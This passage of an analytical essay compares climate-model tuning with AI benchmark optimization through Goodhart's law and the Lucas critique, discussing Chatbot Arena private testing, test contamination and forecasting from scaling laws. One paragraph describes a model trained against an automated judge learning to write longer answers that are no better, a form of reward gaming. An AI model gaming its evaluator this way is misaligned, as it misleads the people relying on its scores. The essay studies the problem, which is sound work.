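The reported margins of error for these two scores were about 21 points. If these are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The highest score among N identical versions would then exceed their true score by an average of 6 points for N = 2, 17 for N = 10 and 22 for N = 27. These figures include only the effect of luck, which should shrink if the published version keeps collecting votes.

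Real versions differ, so a developer has more to choose from. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had been candidates for release, the scores were 1059 and 1097. Their simulations don't settle how large the benefit usually is, since in one passage testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another testing 20 adds about 50. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one available to the public, so a forecaster might combine the score of one model with the agent performance of another.

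Private testing also gives companies more data. A developer may be able to collect and train on the question behind each vote, and the researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent. Eighty-three models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. Past questions are useful because people repeat them, and 7 percent of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

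To test how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same amount, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the examples coming from Chatbot Arena. They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of a version of Llama 3.1 on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
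|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The gain came from practice rather than selection, and it may be real for people who ask the kinds of questions Chatbot Arena collects. But the higher win rate shouldn't be taken as a sign of more knowledge. Agent forecasts based on head-to-head ratings could be distorted by such gains.

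The experiment itself relies on a correlation across models. The researchers treat ArenaHard as a substitute for real votes because the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6 percent. Training a model on arena data could weaken that correlation too, for instance if the model learned a style that GPT-4o rates higher than people do.

Developers can also choose how a model is tested. Zhang, Da and colleagues warn that their GSM8K scores may be lower than the published ones because they used one standard prompt instead of the best prompt for each model. In the ARC and HellaSwag experiment, changing the format while keeping the same questions changed the newer models' lead by more than 10 points.

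### Fresh and private tests

The best protection against exposure is a test that developers have never seen, so Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private. They promised to release it in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent. This gave other researchers a date by which they could check the problems, and kept the test private for as long as it was likely to be useful. The questions could still leak, because the team had to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models. They kept a few additional problems in reserve in case that happened.

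OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and adding marker strings so that developers can find test files and remove them from training data. It also favours tasks that experts write privately and reviewers grade by hand, which would avoid many of the faults in SWE-bench but costs much more. Small private tests give noisier scores, too. On a test with 1,205 problems, a score near 70 percent has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the difference between scores on two tests of similar size has a standard error of about 1.9 points. An 8-point drop is clearly more than chance, but a 3-point drop in a single model may not be.

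The remedy for selection is to publish every result. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to bar developers from withdrawing scores and to limit each company to a small number of private versions at a time, such as three. A forecaster could then use the average score of a developer's versions, or at least see how many versions the best one was chosen from.

None of these measures stops developers from training models for a test. A developer who knows that a private test contains grade-school word problems can train a model on other grade-school word problems. To find out whether that training helps with other tasks, researchers need a different kind of test, ideally the task they want to forecast.

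### Whether forecasts have failed

Image recognition gives some reason for optimism. For years, researchers compared their systems on the same public test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could have adapted their methods to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt cite it among several studies which found that the ranking of systems carried over surprisingly well to new data, although absolute scores often did not. Other studies they cite found that ImageNet rankings also carried over to different image collections.

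The benchmark was therefore still useful for comparing systems after years of reuse. This is probably partly because ImageNet came with a standard training set, so the competing systems had been trained on largely the same data. Language model developers choose their own data, which may be why their benchmarks disagreed until every model was trained on the same practice material. Forecasters also need more than a stable ranking. If all scores drop by different amounts but stay in the same order, a formula fitted to the old scores gives wrong predictions.

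The leading models' results on GSM1k are also encouraging, and Ruan and colleagues' published formulas worked on newer models too. Some of those models' developers had probably trained on the benchmarks' tasks, so ordinary optimization did not ruin the forecasts within a few months.

The studies of practice, exposure and selection all examined the benchmark scores themselves, and none showed an observational scaling law failing because developers had optimized its predictors. The experiment with arena data comes closest, since it raised one score and left another almost unchanged, but it used only three copies of one small model and didn't include a forecast.

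A direct test would need an observational scaling law fitted before its benchmarks became important targets, and results on the forecast task for later models from many developers. If optimization had made the law less accurate, those models should do worse on the task than their scores predict. The shortfall should be largest for the developers who gained most from practice, exposure or selection. Researchers could estimate the gain from exposure with fresh questions, and the gain from practice by giving the models the same training. They would also have to measure the task with something other than a public benchmark, because developers might have optimized for that too.

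## Where climate tuning and benchmark optimization differ

The climate and AI cases both rest on the same three premises:

1. Researchers find a relation between X and Y across models whose builders were not trying to produce it.
2. Builders then change their models, or choose between versions, to get a particular value of X.
3. The old line keeps giving good forecasts only if this also moves Y, by about as much as the line predicts.

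The last premise is about the line rather than the correlation because the correlation can fall even when the line is still a fair guide, as happens with shared-process tuning in the worked example.

Developers in both fields were already paying some attention to the predictors when researchers found the relations. Climate modellers could hardly have tuned to the snow ratio before Hall and Qu proposed it, but some groups had already tuned to the twentieth-century temperature record. In AI, some developers were probably training on tasks like those in MMLU and GSM8K before Ruan and colleagues fitted their law, so the law already includes the average effect of that practice.

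AI developers clearly tune their models to the predictor. Climate modellers do this for the radiation budget, but hardly at all for the snow ratio. In both fields, it is uncertain whether tuning also changes the outcome being forecast. It did in HadCM3 and mostly didn't in the Paris model. Some benchmark gains reflect better mathematics, while others reflect familiarity with multiple choice. The argument that tuning weakens correlations applies more clearly to benchmarks than to published emergent constraints.

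### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in the 1970s. In *Problems of monetary management*, the source of Goodhart's law, Goodhart (1975) examined the troubled results of Britain's 1971 change in its approach to monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the law's original wording: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

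The blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018) gives the law's background, apparently in Goodhart's own words, though the blog doesn't name the author. Central banks had begun to control the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to choose the one with the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen. The oil shock could have disturbed all the relations, but it doesn't explain why those for the chosen measures seemed to do worst. The writer describes the law as a humorous remark based on limited observation.

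Chance may explain part of why these correlations weaken. If a bank picks the measure with the most stable record, some of that stability was probably luck, and the correlation will tend to look weaker afterwards even if nobody tries to control the measure. Emergent constraints have the same problem, because researchers look for strong correlations and publish those.

The climate archives show almost the opposite pattern. The constraint based on past warming, the predictor modellers know best, held up in CMIP6, while several constraints based on less familiar predictors weakened.

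Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave a general reason to expect relations in economic data to break down. They result from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect policymakers to do, so a change of policy can change the relations. One of his examples is the relation between inflation and output, which in simplified form is

output above trend = k·(inflation − expected inflation)

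A business sees its own prices rise before it knows what has happened to prices elsewhere. If inflation is unexpectedly high, the business partly mistakes it for stronger demand and produces more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output 0.5 percent above trend. If people expect 2 percent inflation and it turns out to be 4 percent, output rises 1 percent above trend. If the government then holds inflation at 4 percent to keep output there, output returns to trend once people expect 4 percent.

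The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model, k is proportional to

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If σ² grows, a business learns less from its own prices and responds less to them, so the line flattens. Uneven gains flattened the line in the worked example for the same mathematical reason.

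Lucas's argument applies fairly well to benchmarks. Developers know that people judge their models by the scores and train accordingly. If practice raises every score by the same amount, the line shifts, as it does when expected inflation changes. If practice raises some scores much more than others, the line flattens. The argument applies poorly to climate because only the modellers respond to the predictor. Their choices change the models but not how the Earth's snow and clouds respond to warming.

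### The real climate and the next language model

Researchers use an emergent constraint by applying a relationship fitted across climate models to a real-world observation, which modellers can't change. Tuning can obscure that relationship in newer models, but researchers can still use it if they have an older archive of model runs.

An AI forecaster instead enters the score of the model whose performance she wants to predict, and that model's developer can raise the score by optimizing for the benchmark. If the developer does this, even a perfectly estimated line gives a wrong forecast, and keeping data on older models doesn't help.

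Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, analyse a similar situation, in which a statistician fits a formula to clean data and the people it is later applied to manipulate their own values at a known cost. Hennessy and Goodhart show how to correct the formula in advance, by lowering the slopes if the cost depends on the percentage change in a value and the intercept if it depends on the absolute change. To apply this to benchmarks, a forecaster would have to know what it costs each developer to gain a point without improving the model. Developers are also usually trying to impress customers or reach the top of a leaderboard, and have little reason to concentrate on whichever benchmark has the largest weight in a forecaster's formula.

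AI forecasters have one advantage because they are predicting another model of the same kind, while a climate constraint also has to hold on the real Earth.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a measure can break its relation to a goal. In one, which they call regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest values of an imperfect measure also selects upward errors in it. This happens when a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes the best score. Climate modellers instead want a version close to the observation, so they end up selecting errors that cancel.

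In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure into a range where the old relation no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Forecasters risk extremal Goodhart whenever new models score higher than any they used to fit the line, although the agent forecast for GPT-4 turned out well. Climate tuning usually moves X towards the middle of the models' range, so extremal Goodhart describes it poorly. Tuning can still push parameters to extreme values, as it did with several in HadCM3.

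Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in the system and changes how the measure and the goal are connected. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, students' scores on two tests are correlated, and a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills. The correlation will probably fall because only other factors still produce it, but the students are not necessarily worse off. Shared-process tuning is similar. The difference is that Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model sets the shared cause to the same value everywhere, while climate developers give each climate model a different p to offset its q.

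Separate-process tuning and exposure to test questions are closer to metric manipulation, as when a teacher simply changes the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a related case in AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, an automated judge may learn to reward length, and a model trained to score well with the judge will write longer answers that are no better. The paper predicted that this would look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments, so the pattern of results might not reveal the cause.

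The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A company that privately tests many versions of a model to climb a leaderboard comes closest to adversarial Goodhart. Ordinary practice on benchmark tasks fits poorly because developers also want to prepare models for their users. Climate modellers and the researchers who use their models share the goal of accurate projections.

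Manheim and Garrabrant's definition also assumes that the person optimizing the measure is pursuing the goal. A modeller who balances the radiation budget usually isn't aiming at any particular climate sensitivity. The Max Planck Institute's team, which chose a sensitivity of about 3 °C, was an exception.

### Fixed targets and rising scores

Climate modellers have no reason to push X further once it matches the observation, so tuning brings the models' values of X closer together. Benchmark scores have no such stopping point below the maximum. Developers raise them by different amounts, which can spread the models' scores further apart, as in the worked example's case of uneven gains.

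Eventually the scores approach the maximum and the differences between models shrink. Suppose a model of ability a answers a share 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) of the questions correctly. Two models with abilities of 0 and 1 score 50 and 73 percent. If both improve by 3, they score 95 and 98 percent, so the gap falls from 23 points to 3, although their abilities still differ by 1. On a test with 500 questions, the first gap is nearly eight times its standard error and the second is less than three times. Faulty questions make this worse, as they did in SWE-bench Verified.

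Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar physical example of extremal Goodhart. An instrument may read too low when the wind is stronger than it was designed for, so the relation between measured wind and storm damage changes at the top of the scale. A forecaster who fits a straight line to scores near the maximum has the same problem. Taking the logit of the scores removes the curvature if the curve has the right shape, but it can't reduce the random error.

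*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports several language models' forecasts of future benchmark scores. The forecasts for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, clustered tightly near the maximum. Forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, varied much more. These are guesses rather than measured scores, so they are weak evidence that the real scores will cluster.

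When models' scores on a benchmark bunch together, a forecaster has little spread in the predictor, just as when climate models are tightly tuned to an observation. The problem is easier to fix for benchmarks, because researchers can write a harder test on which the same models differ again. Climate researchers have to find a different observation on which their models still disagree, since they can't make the original one harder to match.

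### How soon a forecast can be checked

Researchers can check a forecast of an AI model's performance as soon as somebody tests the model, often within months. Climate researchers must wait decades to see how much the Earth warms, and even then they will not observe ECS directly. Each year of temperature data partly checks their forecast, but natural variability can hide an error for a long time.

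Lucas considered his critique fundamental for comparing policies, but thought it only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts. Economic forecasters re-estimated their equations often. When an equation's recent predictions were too high, they lowered its intercept by the average error, and Lucas credits this habit for the success of the Wharton model's forecasts. Similarly, if recent models have scored 5 points below forecast on an agent task, AI forecasters can lower the next forecast by 5 points. This corrects a shift that all developers share, but not the differences between them. It also lags behind sudden changes, such as a new kind of training data or, in Lucas's example, a temporary tax surcharge that immediately changes how much people spend out of their income.

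*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) shows how strict such a check can be. The researchers fixed their method for predicting when a capability would appear during training, then scored it once on ten new training runs. All ten results fell within the predicted intervals. The method also raised no false alarms in 18 other runs where the researchers had prevented the capability from developing. But ten runs is a small sample. Intervals that are right only 75 percent of the time would pass such a test about 6 percent of the time. The experiment also did not involve developers competing for benchmark scores.

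### Incentives

Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. As long as readers accept this, a high score is good publicity for a company that sells access to its model. The private testing on Chatbot Arena fits this incentive, although it doesn't show how much business a higher rank brings. Customers limit the incentive to some extent because, as Kearns points out, they care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it did on one mathematics test. A model that only scores well will disappoint them.

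Climate modellers match observations because an unbalanced model drifts and because colleagues distrust a model that gets today's climate wrong. They gain little from matching an obscure predictor. They may have a stronger reason to stay near a published ECS range, but that reason is professional rather than commercial.

AI developers' incentives could also change direction. If regulators restricted models with high scores for dangerous capabilities, a developer might prefer a low score, and forecasts based on the scores would be too low.

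### When optimizing the predictor helps

One objection is that optimizing for a good benchmark builds the capability it measures. If the only way to do well on a programming test is to program well, developers who optimize for the score will produce models that program better. By the same argument, tuning a climate model to a good observable improves its projection, as Hall and Qu hoped.

The benchmark argument holds only if real improvement is the easiest way to raise the score. Kearns cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' performance. A developer may be able to raise a model's score on such a test by training it on the test's usual wording. The argument also requires that the forecast task depend on the capability that improved.

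Even if both conditions hold, the forecast can fail. Suppose the old line predicts 6 extra points on an agent task for every 10 points on a programming test, and a developer's training adds 10 points on the test and 2 on the agent task. The model is better at both, but the forecast is 4 points too high. The line stays accurate only if every developer's gains keep roughly the old proportion.

How much harm the errors do also depends on how large they can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest case,

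M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ both follow bell curves with equal spread, a model that scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points better in true ability. Choosing a higher score still helps, just less than it seems to. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in ability, the relation reverses at the top, and the highest scores tend to go with lower ability. This could happen with benchmarks if most developers gained little from practice or exposure and a few gained a great deal. The maximum score limits the error on a single test, but head-to-head ratings have no maximum.

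Tuning improves a climate projection only if the mismatch in X comes mainly from the process that drives Y and developers correct it there. The observation must also be accurate, because an error in it would push every model's forecast in the same direction.

If those conditions hold, climate researchers can do without the correlation, because the models' projections have improved and no longer need correcting with a fitted line. An AI forecaster still needs the line after developers have improved their models, because she has to predict what the next ones will do.
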